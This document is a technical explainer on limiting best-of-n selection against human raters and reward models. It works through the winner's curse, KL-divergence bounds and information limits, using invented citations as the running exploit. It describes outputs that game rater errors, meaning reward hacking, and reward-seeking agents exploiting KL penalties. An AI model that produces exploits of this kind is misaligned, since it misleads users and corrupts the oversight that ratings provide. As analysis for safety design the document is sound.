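# Limiting best-of-n and quantilized selection against raters

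## Choosing among outputs by approval, and why one would limit it

Best-of-n sampling gets better outputs from a generative AI model without retraining it. The operator draws several outputs for the same prompt, has a judge rate them, and keeps the one with the highest rating. The method is simple and works well, but judges make mistakes, so selecting for high ratings also selects, to some degree, for outputs that the judge has overrated. Operators can limit this effect by comparing fewer outputs or by using a gentler rule than always keeping the top-rated one.

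The *reference model* is the model before any selection. For each prompt, the operator samples n outputs from this model as *candidates* for selection. A *rater* judges the candidates, and is a person unless the text names an AI judge. The *approval score* is the rating a rater gives an output. *True quality* is how good the output is by the standard that raters are meant to apply. For a question-answering model, that standard might be "correct, and supported by the sources it cites", whereas the approval score reflects whether the answer looked correct and well supported to a rater who had only a few minutes to check it. An *exploit* is an output that gets a high approval score because of a rater's error rather than its true quality.

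In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give the standard definition of best-of-n as drawing n independent samples from the reference model and returning the one with the highest score. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the reference model. Raising n raises the score but also moves the outputs away from what the reference model would normally produce. Researchers usually measure this drift as a KL divergence.

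The gap between approval and true quality is an old practical problem. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that an earlier summarization project produced summaries that its hired labelers rated highly but its researchers thought were fairly poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained their own labelers much more closely. Those labelers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Labeler training cannot remove the remaining disagreement among the researchers, who set the standard but differed about a quarter of the time on how to apply it.

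### Who does the choosing

The simplest arrangement is that people choose directly. A rater reads the n candidates and picks one, and the only errors in play are the rater's own. Reading is slow, so n stays small, and very often it is two. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes in which users compared two answers to their own question and marked the better one. (The two answers came from different models, so this is not best-of-two in the strict sense, but the act of choosing is the same.)

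A *reward model* can score outputs in place of human raters. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train the model on those comparisons to predict which output a person would pick. Computing time rather than human patience then limits the number of candidates, so n can reach the hundreds. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons for a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. They used it to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers, and people preferred the best-of-64 answers to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time. However, a reward model reproduces the mistakes in its training comparisons, and it makes prediction errors of its own on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

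The operator can also hand the candidates to an *AI judge*, a language model instructed to say which output is better, without collecting comparisons first. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, gave four language models a scientific question and two answers with citations, and asked for "A" or "B". Human raters of the same answers could open the cited sources, but the AI judges could not. The judges' preferences differed from people's. For example, two of the four strongly favored longer answers, while people showed no significant preference on length. One of the four had been trained as a reward model, so the two kinds of automatic chooser overlap in practice. The distinction still matters to anyone setting a limit, because measuring people's mistakes reveals little about an AI judge's.

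The harm an exploit does depends on what happens to the winners. An operator may show each winner to the user who asked, in which case an exploit misleads that user. Developers may also use winners as training data, and an exploit there can make the next model produce more of the same. Beirami and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama 2 was fine-tuned on best-of-n outputs, and that several groups have since trained models whose single outputs imitate best-of-n winners.

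### Why the top-rated candidate is overrated

Suppose a rater's approval of each candidate equals the candidate's true quality plus an error, and the errors average zero. The candidate with the highest approval is still overrated on average, because picking the highest approval selects for errors in the candidate's favor as well as for quality.

Economists call this the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated the item the most. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to best-of-n. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, had shown that it affects anyone who chooses the option with the highest noisy estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the winner with the truly best candidate. The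 winner's approval is at least as high, because it won, and its true quality is at most as high. So the winner is overrated by at least as much as the truly best candidate, whose overrating is zero on average because nobody picked it for its score.

How much the winner is overrated depends on n and on how much the candidates differ in true quality. If they are all equally good and the rater's errors follow a normal distribution, the winner of two is overrated by 0.56 standard deviations of the rater's error, the winner of four by 1.03 and the winner of ten by 1.54. Real differences in quality reduce the overrating. With three options, it falls from 0.85 when they are equally good to 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. The three-option figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after finding a mistake in their simulation.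 The original paper, which still circulates, gives 0.22 instead of 0.54. One model's answers to the same prompt are often close in quality, so the overrating will probably be near the high end of that range.

Rating errors distort selection only when they differ from one candidate to the next. If a rater misreads the question and gives every answer two points too many, the ranking stays the same.

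Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the curse in language-model systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring of four rewrites. The final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the 16 test items used for selection than on fresh items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The candidates were instructions rather than answers, and the "rater" was a small test, but the same statistics apply when raters choose among answers. The results also suggest that more precise ratings shrink the curse. Averaging over more raters would reduce random errors, but not errors that all the raters make.

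That caveat matters because, with the well-behaved errors above, the winner is worse than its score but still at least as good, on average, as a random candidate, and extra candidates do not make it worse. More candidates do harm only if some outputs have errors large enough to outweigh the differences in quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes a competition between the highest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored incorrect one. More samples tend to raise both scores, and whether they help depends on which ends up higher. In several experiments, true quality first rose with n and then fell.

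### A running example: the invented citation

Suppose a question-answering model cites sources in its answers. One sample in 200 contains a convincing but invented citation, and raters always prefer such an answer to an ordinary one. The candidates are independent samples from the reference model.

With a single sample, a user sees an invented citation 0.5% of the time. With n candidates, the raters select this exploit whenever at least one candidate contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ. For small n this is close to n times 0.5%, so it is about 2% for four candidates and 7.7% for sixteen. It reaches 27% at 64 candidates and passes one half at 139. The raters are unchanged and the model still invents citations at the same rate, but a larger pool gives the raters more opportunities to fall for one.

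Nakano and colleagues come closest to the example of raters who always prefer the invented citation. Their labelers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot, and the researchers warned that their procedure gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that labelers would find convincing, whether or not these reflected the evidence fairly. Miroyan and colleagues found that users tended to favor answers with more citations, and that citations irrelevant to the claim beside them were associated with user preference almost as strongly as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). These are correlations, and the comparison of relevant with irrelevant citations rests on about 800 conversations labeled by a language model, but they suggest that many users don't open the cited sources.

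By contrast, Hou and colleagues found that when researchers compared two answers to a scientific question, an answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which it had more citations than the other. A more varied set of sources raised its chance by 1.8 points. In a second, much smaller dataset, expert raters also marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list, which is probably the most visible kind of citation error.

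Neither study isolated invented citations, so neither settles the question. It seems safe to say that "always" is a worst case, and that expert raters with access to the sources would do better than the example assumes. If raters in the example recognized and rejected half of the invented citations, the effective rate would be one in 400, and the risk at 64 candidates would be 15% instead of 27%.

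### What a limit costs

Lowering n gives up the quality that the extra candidates would have added. An upper estimate of this loss assumes that, exploits aside, approval tracks true quality perfectly. Under that assumption, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if quality is normally distributed, the best of n candidates is on average at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean output, a bound that grows very slowly with n. Beirami and colleagues prove a related bound: the winner beats a single unselected output in at most n/(n+1) of cases. The table compares both bounds with the risk in the running example.

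| Candidates (n) | Chance that an invented citation wins | Average quality of the best of n, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible win rate against one unselected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.03 | 80% |
| 16 | 7.7% | 1.77 | 94% |
| 64 | 27% | 2.34 | 98% |
| 200 | 63% | 2.75 | 99.5% |

Most of the quality gain comes when the number of candidates is small, and most of the risk comes when it is large. Going from 4 candidates to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations of quality and 5.7 percentage points of risk, which is worthwhile unless an invented citation does as much harm as losing about 13 standard deviations of quality. That threshold falls to about 3 standard deviations from 16 to 64 candidates, and to about 1 from 64 to 200. Two people who agree on every number in the table should therefore stop at quite different numbers of candidates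 if one considers an invented citation a nuisance and the other considers it a disaster.

Real raters are noisier than this, so candidates beyond the first few dozen presumably add less than the table implies. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), best-of-n performance on dialogue and summarization levelled off after roughly 64 to 128 samples. This agrees with the arithmetic, but the largest n tested was 128, so the plateau is based on very few data points.

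A person setting a limit therefore needs to know how often the reference model produces exploits, how reliably the raters fall for them, and how much harm one exploit does compared with a slightly duller answer. The first is hard to measure because an exploit is by definition something the raters miss. *Whether or Where?* (2026) separates three questions that people often conflate: whether quality declines at all as n grows, at what n the decline starts, and how fast quality falls afterwards. An operator who knows only that quality declines at some point cannot choose a number. The operator could also keep a large pool and pick at random from its best-rated fraction instead of taking the top candidate. A limit on n is meaningful only if it counts all the selection that takes place, including any that went into making the reference model and any that happens when somebody dislikes the winner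 and presses "regenerate".

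## How much selection n candidates apply

The number of candidates limits how much more likely selection can make any output, whichever outputs the raters favor. Replacing approval scores with percentiles makes this easy to see, because the calculation then no longer depends on the scores themselves.

### The winner's place on the percentile scale

Each possible output has a percentile u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the reference model's outputs for that prompt that score no higher. An output at u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what the model would produce. For now, we assume that no two outputs tie and that each output is very improbable, as is usual for paragraph-length answers. A random sample from the model is then equally likely to land anywhere on the scale.

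Best-of-n keeps the highest of n such samples. The winner lies at or below u only if all n samples do, which happens with probability uⁿ when the samples are independent. Differentiating uⁿ gives the winner's probability density:

density of the winner at u = n·uⁿ⁻¹

An unselected sample has density 1 everywhere, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which selection raises or lowers the probability of an output at percentile u. With four candidates, outputs at the top become four times as likely, outputs at the 70th percentile 1.4 times as likely, and outputs at the median half as likely. With sixteen candidates, the factor at the median is about 0.0005, so outputs near the median are almost never selected.

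Multiplying the density by u and integrating from 0 to 1 gives the winner's mean percentile, n/(n+1). This is also the winner's win rate against an unselected output, because an output at percentile u beats a fresh sample with probability u. Beirami and colleagues explain the result intuitively without calculus. If n + 1 samples are drawn and one is held back while the other n compete, each sample is equally likely to be the best of all n + 1, so the one held back beats the winner with probability 1/(n+1).

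Going from n candidates to n + 1 raises the best candidate's mean percentile by 1/((n+1)(n+2)). The second candidate adds about 17 percentile points, and the seventeenth adds about a third of a point.

### The drift in nats

The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the factor above, averaged over the outputs that selection produces. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, interpret it as expected evidence, meaning how strongly the outputs would show an observer, on average, that they came from the changed distribution rather than the original, with zero nats meaning that the two are indistinguishable.

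For best-of-n the average takes two steps. The logarithm of n·uⁿ⁻¹ is log n + (n−1)·log u, so the only unknown is the winner's average log u. For a random sample, −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the largest u and therefore the smallest −log u, and the smallest of n independent draws from that distribution has mean 1/n. The winner's average log u is then −1/n, which gives

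KL = log n − (n−1)/n

Keeping the best of n candidates applies less than log n nats of selection, and the gap approaches one nat as n grows. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, points out that one might guess log n because keeping the best of n is roughly like sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution. The guess is too high because many winners fall below the top 1/n.

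| Candidates (n) | Winner's mean percentile | KL divergence by the formula, in nats | Largest factor by which any output's probability can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 2 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 4 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 16 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.9 | 1,000 |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 10.0 | 60,000 |

KL divergence grows very slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 64 candidates to 60,000 multiplies the candidates by more than 900 but the KL divergence by only about three. OpenAI treated this as the main limitation of best-of-n, since an operator who wants a lot of optimization has to generate a very large number of samples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports one experiment that used 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. Someone who wants to limit selection has reason to read the KL column cautiously,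 because a modest rise in nats can correspond to a very large rise in the last column.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL formula, which researchers had used for years as an exact equality, is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far lower.

The counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which raters prefer. The worse output wins only if all n samples are the worse one, so its probability falls to 1/2ⁿ and the better output's rises to 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The better output's probability can at most double, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. It is 0.13 nats at n = 2, 0.46 at n = 4 and about 0.69 at n = 16, where the formula gives 1.84. The formula's value keeps rising as n grows.

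The percentile scale shows where the excess comes from. An output with probability one half fills half of the scale. A larger n moves the winner's position towards the upper end of that half, and the formula counts this movement as drift even though every position in the half is the same output. More generally, if the outputs that score below a given output have total probability a, and adding that output brings the total to b, it wins with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The formula is exact only in the limit where each output's share of the scale shrinks to zero. OpenAI's post states this condition as a requirement that the distribution have no point masses. A language model has a finite vocabulary and gives each of its outputs positive probability, so it never quite meets the condition.

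The formula is often accurate. If no output has probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so the error is small when n²δ is much smaller than 1. With 64 candidates, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 nats if no output has a probability above about one in 800,000. Paragraph-length answers will usually meet that requirement easily, but short factual answers won't. When the researchers put questions such as "What is the capital of France?" to a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model, the formula was already inaccurate at about 20 candidates because the model kept producing the same answer.

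Ties also violate the assumptions, and they are common when people rate on a five-point scale. Beirami and colleagues assumed that every output has a distinct score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof of the upper bound, which allows different outputs to share a score under a technical condition that amounts to breaking ties without further favoritism.

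For operators who want a closer figure, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator. Language models can report the probability of an output they have produced, so the operator looks up the winner's probability w under the reference model and computes

(1−w)ⁿ·[log n + (n−1)·log(1−w) − (n−1)/n] + [1−(1−w)ⁿ]·log([1−(1−w)ⁿ]/w)

The first half of the estimator applies the continuous calculation to everything below the winner, and the second half treats the winner as a single slice filling the top w of the percentile scale. The result approaches the old formula when the winner is very improbable (nw far below 1). When nw is large, it approaches log(1/w), the divergence of a system that always gives the same answer. The operator then averages the result over repeated selections. In the two-output example, the estimator gives 0.18, 0.50 and 0.69 nats at n = 2, 4 and 16, against true values of 0.13,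 0.46 and 0.69.

The estimator never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of randomly generated cases produced no exception. The estimator can be noisy when the winner's probability depends heavily on whether some rare, high-scoring output is among the candidates.

The formula errs by overestimating drift, so an operator who uses it to choose n for a limit of one nat will get at most one nat of drift. The bigger problem is that drift at a fixed n varies by prompt. Drift is close to the formula's value when the prompt asks for an essay and close to zero when it asks for a capital city, and an average over prompts will hide this variation.

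### No output can gain more than a factor of n

Best-of-n can select an output only if it is among the n candidates. If an output has probability p under the reference model, the chance that it appears among n samples is at most np. So best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the reference model. The same bound holds for any class of outputs, such as all answers that contain an invented citation.

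The *upweighting factor* of a selection method is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any single output. For best-of-n, it is at most n. No smaller bound holds in general, because the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ reaches n at the top of the scale, where u = 1. Mroueh gets the same figure by bounding a family of divergences between best-of-n and the reference model. At the end of the family where only the largest factor matters, his bound is log n.

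This guarantee makes no assumption about the raters, who could be careless, biased or actively looking for exploits. It holds even if the samples are correlated, provided each one taken alone comes from the reference model. It also extends to harm of any size. If some harm averages c per output in the reference model, it averages at most nc per winner, however the harm is spread over the outputs. The guarantee requires knowing something about p or c, and it gives no useful protection against exploits that the reference model already produces often.

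For most exploits, np is pessimistic because it assumes that raters rank the exploit above everything else. If an exploit fools raters moderately well and lands at the 90th percentile, selection multiplies its probability by 2.9 with four candidates and 3.3 with sixteen, and never by more than 3.9. With 64 candidates the factor is 0.08, so the exploit is rarer than it was without selection, because some better-rated output nearly always beats it. For an exploit at the 99th percentile, the factor peaks at about 37, near 100 candidates, and then declines too. Only exploits at the extreme top keep gaining as n grows. A larger n therefore changes which kinds of exploit win as well as how many, and exploits that raters scored as merely decent answers at n = 4 are poor evidence of what will win at n = 256.

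The limit applies to whole outputs. Some systems instead apply best-of-n to blocks of text, sampling n continuations of a few dozen words, keeping the best and continuing from there. Beirami and colleagues show that the bound on KL divergence then grows in proportion to the number of blocks. Ten blocks with four candidates each can reach 6.4 nats, more than choosing among 1,000 complete answers. The upweighting factor grows even faster, since each block can multiply an output's probability by four, and 4¹⁰ is about a million. Judging how much selection a "best-of-4" system applies therefore requires knowing whether it chooses among whole outputs or blocks, and how many blocks it uses.

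### The exploit's gain against the quality gain

The invented citation appears in one output in 200 and ranks at the top of the scale, so its chance of being selected from n candidates is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, as before. The last column of the table shows the rise in this risk divided by the rise in mean percentile since the row above.

| Candidates (n) | Upper bound np | Chance that an invented citation wins | Winner's mean percentile | Added risk per percentile point gained |
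|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% | – |
| 4 | 2% | 2.0% | 80% | 0.05 points |
| 16 | 8% | 7.7% | 94.1% | 0.4 points |
| 64 | 32% | 27% | 98.5% | 4.5 points |
| 256 | no limit | 72% | 99.6% | 39 points |

The bound np is nearly exact below about 10% and useless above 100%. An operator who wants to keep the risk low will be in the range where np is accurate enough.

Each time the number of candidates quadruples, gaining another percentile point adds about ten times as much risk. One more candidate adds p(1−p)ⁿ to the risk, which barely changes while np is small, but it adds only 1/((n+1)(n+2)) to the mean percentile, which shrinks roughly as 1/n². If exploits are rarer than one in 200, the problem appears at a larger n, but the added risk per percentile point still grows in the same way.

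The later gains look somewhat smaller in percentiles than in standard deviations of quality. But these are percentiles of approval, so responses with invented citations count as successes. At n = 256, the winner's mean percentile is 99.6%, even though 72% of the winners are exploits.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) describes this split between approval and true quality for reward models in general. The win rate of best-of-n, measured by the reward model, keeps rising with n, while the loss in true quality from the model's errors can grow in proportion to √n. The square root comes from the percentile density, because the selection factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ has an average square of n²/(2n−1). If ε is the root-mean-square error of the approval scores over the reference model's outputs, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the winner's average overrating is at most ε·n/√(2n−1), which is close to ε·√(n/2)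 for large n. This limit is 1.5ε for four candidates, 2.9ε for sixteen and 5.7ε for 64.

With normally distributed errors and equally good candidates, the actual overrating is much smaller, about 1.0ε, 1.8ε and 2.3ε. Rare, large errors bring it closer to the limit. If invented citations are the raters' only mistake, best-of-64 overrates the winner by 3.9ε on average. Selecting against one set of raters can therefore be much safer than selecting against another with the same typical error, and a test that measures only how often raters are right on ordinary outputs will not distinguish the two.

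### Why a cap on KL divergence protects less than a cap on n

Some operators state their limit as a KL budget, which allows any method of selection as long as the outputs stay within a set number of nats of the reference model. A KL penalty is the usual restraint in reinforcement learning, which has no n to limit because it trains the model towards high approval instead of choosing among samples. A KL budget is considerably weaker than a limit on candidates, although it looks like a more general version of the same limit.

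Suppose a selection method takes an output that the reference model produces once in a million samples and raises it to 1% of all outputs, leaving the rest in their old proportions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the approximate KL divergence from raising an output's probability from q to a much larger α as α·log(α/q) nats. That is about 0.09 nats here, and the exact figure is 0.08. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, more than twice as much, yet it can at most double the output's probability, to two in a million, while the first method multiplies it by 10,000.

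The discrepancy arises because KL divergence averages the logarithms of the changes in probability. A factor of 10,000 counts only as its logarithm, 9.2, and only in the 1% of cases where the output appears. Best-of-2 changes the probability of nearly every output a little, and those small changes add up to more. The next table gives the most that the one-in-a-million output could gain under each kind of limit. The KL budget in each row is the KL divergence that the formula gives for best-of-n.

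| Candidates (n) | KL budget, in nats | Highest probability under best-of-n | Highest probability under any method with the same KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.0002% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.0004% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.0016% | 17% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.0064% | 27% |

The gap is smaller for the more common invented citation, but still serious. Best-of-16 selects it at most 7.7% of the time, while another method with the same 1.84 nats could select it 48% of the time.

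A tighter KL budget could protect as well as a candidate limit, but it would rule out practically all useful selection. Best-of-100 keeps the probability of the one-in-a-million output to at most 0.01%. To guarantee the same, a KL budget would have to be about 0.0004 nats, one ten-thousandth of what best-of-100 uses.

These figures are the most a budget permits, and a real system might not reach them. The best strategy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/β), up to a common constant, where r is the output's approval score and β is the weight of the penalty. An output's probability grows by a factor of 10,000 relative to other outputs only if its score exceeds theirs by about 9.2β. So the danger depends on whether any exploit scores that much better than ordinary outputs.

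Kwa and colleagues make this condition precise. They call a distribution of scores heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. For such scores, they prove that a change of distribution with an arbitrarily small KL divergence can raise the average score by any amount. They choose a very high threshold t and make scores above it occur with probability c/t. The average rises by about c, and the KL divergence falls towards zero as t increases. If the high scores come from errors, true quality need not improve at all. With light-tailed scores, a small KL divergence permits only a small rise in the average. Mroueh shows that if the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average rises by at most √(2·KL) standard deviations, with KL measured in nats. This limit is 1.13 for best-of-4 and 1.92 for best-of-16, slightly above the actual gains of 1.03 and 1.77 for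 normally distributed scores.

The available measurements suggest light tails. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 responses from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama model and scored them with Starling, an open reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched directly for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence but raise the average score by less than 0.03. A KL budget works well against such gibberish.

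Unlike gibberish, an invented citation is fluent text that the reference model produces at a low but ordinary rate, so selection can favor it strongly while using little of a KL budget. Approval on a five-point scale cannot be heavy-tailed, but the scale does not limit the harm an exploit does. A KL budget that keeps average approval within bounds can still allow one seriously harmful answer to become common.

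Cohen and colleagues point out that a good imitator of people, when in an unfamiliar situation, has to leave some probability on actions those people would never take, because it cannot rule them out. An agent that maximizes reward can amplify that probability with only a small increase in KL divergence. They prove that, for an idealized learner, the KL divergence needed to switch to near-optimal reward-seeking after a novel event does not depend on how much human data the imitator saw. They found the same tendency when they trained a real language model with a KL penalty, and they describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. The protection from limiting n also depends on how small the leftover probability is, but best-of-n selection can multiply it by at most n.

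Gao and colleagues similarly concluded from their experiments that KL should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. A small, well-targeted change can alter a model's behavior substantially while adding little KL, and other changes increase KL without affecting approval or quality. They also found that KL increases very differently under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Within best-of-n, KL is still a convenient scale because each n has its own value.

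Recent theory has moved towards measures that respond more strongly to large factors. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) repeats an argument from earlier work that KL penalties can be too weak to reliably prevent the exploitation of reward-model errors. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use a penalty based on the average factor instead of the average logarithm (the chi-squared divergence). By that measure, the one-in-a-million change no longer looks small, because its average factor is about 101, compared with 1.33 for best-of-2.

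Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use a penalty that is even closer to a candidate limit. They choose a cap M and penalize only the probability that selection adds beyond M times the reference model's. Plain best-of-n incurs no penalty when n is at most M, whereas the one-in-a-million change exceeds a cap of 2 by nearly the full 1%. They also prove that the chi-squared penalty can do arbitrarily worse than theirs when win rate is the goal, so the more sensitive measure is not necessarily better. Both penalties are meant for operators who want to draw many candidates without the full increase in exploits that would otherwise follow. An operator who is content with a small n gets the cap on every output's probability without having to estimate anything.

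## How much a choice reveals about the rater

The number of candidates also limits how much a system can learn from its raters. Each choice is evidence of what the rater likes, including what the rater likes by mistake, but a choice from a short list can reveal only a little. Information theory measures this amount in *bits*, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

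### Picks, rankings and series of judgments

A pick among n candidates has n possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂ n bits. This is the upweighting limit expressed in bits, so a factor of 64 corresponds to six bits. A full ranking can carry more, because n candidates have n! possible orders. Ranking nine answers amounts to picking the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on down to two, and those picks carry at most log₂ 9! bits in total.

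| Candidates (n) | Most bits in one pick | Most bits in a full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 18.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 44 |
| 64 | 6 | 296 |

A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and developers sometimes count their data that way. But the ranking carries only about half as many bits as 36 independent comparisons would, because many of the comparisons follow from others (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). If the operator shows the user only the winner, the order of the other eight doesn't affect what the user sees, though it can still help train a reward model.

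Scores and comments can carry more information than a pick, which carries at most two bits when there are four candidates. Four candidates rated on a five-point scale can receive 625 combinations of scores, or 9.3 bits, and a written comment can carry far more. An operator who caps n at four but also stores the scores and comments therefore collects more than two bits per prompt from the raters.

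Most picks carry less information than the maximum, which is two bits for a choice among four answers. If 85% of raters would choose the same answer and the rest would split evenly among the other three, one rater's pick carries about 0.85 bits. Some of that may be noise, since a rater who picks at random produces two bits that reveal nothing about anyone's standards.

A series of judgments carries at most the sum of the information each judgment can carry. A thousand picks among four candidates carry at most 2,000 bits, and the roughly 16,000 comparisons behind WebGPT's reward model carry at most 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove that this limit holds even when each question depends on earlier answers. They suggest setting an information budget in advance and stopping when it runs out. Such a budget can run out quickly,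 since ten picks among four candidates carry up to 20 bits, about as much as one pick among a million. Repeated training rounds draw on the same budget if the same raters' errors carry over between them.

### How much rating noise can inflate the winner

Russo and Zou were writing about data analysts who examine many results and report the most striking one. An analyst who tests 2,000 genes and reports the one with the highest correlation faces the same winner's curse as an operator who keeps the best-rated of 2,000 answers. Their main result, which they also published in *Controlling Bias in Adaptive Data Analysis Using Information Theory* (2016), limits the curse by the amount of information that the choice carries about the noise. For best-of-n it gives

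average overrating of the winner ≤ σ√(2 log n)

where σ is the size of the rating errors and log is the natural logarithm.

The proof uses the same relation between nats and averages as Mroueh's limit. If the errors spread no further than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, raising their average by Δ takes at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats. A pick among n candidates carries at most log n nats, so Δ is at most σ√(2 log n). The table compares this limit with the actual overrating, both in multiples of σ, when the candidates are equally good and the errors are normal.

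| Candidates (n) | Russo and Zou's limit | Limit counting only information about the winner | Actual overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.52 | 2.34 |

Going from 4 candidates to 64 triples the bits in a pick but raises the limit by only 73%, because the limit is proportional to the square root of the bits.

Most of the gap between the limit and the actual overrating arises because a pick also gives information about the losers. If the winner is at percentile u, each of the n − 1 losers must lie between 0 and u, which provides −log u nats per loser. The average of −log u is 1/n, so the losers account for (n − 1)/n nats in total. The KL formula for best-of-n subtracts exactly this term from log n. Russo and Zou point out that their proof can be loose at this step. Leaving out the losers' share gives the tighter limit in the third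 column, which is Mroueh's limit applied to errors.

The bound holds even if the errors are correlated, and it holds for any rule the rater uses to choose. But it limits only the average over many selections, so a particular winner can be overrated by much more. Russo and Zou also bound the typical size of the error on a single selection, but the constant in that bound may be as large as 36, which makes the bound useless for setting a number.

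The bound also assumes that σ is the same for every candidate. When it varies, Russo and Zou replace it with the root-mean-square σ of the candidates that win. For example, if raters judge long answers less reliably than short ones, long answers will win by luck more often, and a σ measured on typical answers will be too small.

The harder assumption is about what counts as an error. Russo and Zou define a result's true value as its average over repetitions, so only what varies between repetitions counts as error. If repeating means showing the same answers to new raters, a mistake that every rater makes is part of the "true value", and the bound doesn't cover it. The bound can cover shared mistakes only if repeating also means drawing new candidates. Then σ describes how raters' errors vary from one output to another, and the condition on their spread becomes hard to meet.

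Invented citations do not fit that condition well. Suppose one in 200 outputs contains an invented citation, and raters overrate those outputs by an amount h but make no other mistakes. The standard deviation of their errors is about 0.07h. Using that as σ gives a limit of 0.20h for 64 candidates, but the actual average overrating is 0.27h. The theorem still holds, because the standard deviation is the wrong σ for rare, large errors. A safe σ for errors confined to a range is half the width of the range, here h/2, which raises the limit to 1.44h. That limit is correct but no use, since no answer can be overrated by more than h. The earlier bound of n times the exploit's frequency is much more useful for exploits of this kind. The Russo–Zou bound is better suited to the everyday noise of tired or hurried raters.

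For that everyday noise, a pick can carry far less information than log n. Russo and Zou simulated choosing the highest of 1,000 noisy scores, one of which had a higher true value than the rest. As that score's advantage grew from one to four standard deviations, the choice became more predictable and the overrating shrank. In the example where 85% of raters agree on one of four answers, the limit on overrating falls from 1.67σ to 1.08σ. An operator can estimate the information in a pick by showing the same candidates to several raters and counting how often they agree, although raters also agree when they all fall for the same exploit.

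### Asking people and asking a model of them

When a person reads the candidates, n limits how much the system can learn from that person in one judgment. People often confuse this limit with a limit on n when a reward model scores the candidates. In that case, the system gets no new information from people, however large n is.

A reward model's information about people comes from the human comparisons used to train it and from the underlying language model's training text. Scoring more outputs doesn't add to it. If an operator used a reward model trained on 16,000 comparisons to choose answers to a million prompts, the comparisons would have supplied at most 0.016 bits per answer. Each answer could still be the best of 64, and exploits could be up to 64 times as common among the chosen answers as in the reference model's outputs.

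In this case, a larger n means a wider search through the errors already in the reward model. The model gives some outputs too high a score every time, and each additional candidate is another chance to find one. The Russo–Zou bound still applies to each selection, with σ now standing for the reward model's errors, so the possible overrating grows with n while the information from people stays the same. A cap on human judgments therefore does not limit this search. An operator has to set n from evidence about the reward model's errors, and a large budget for human raters is no reason to raise it.

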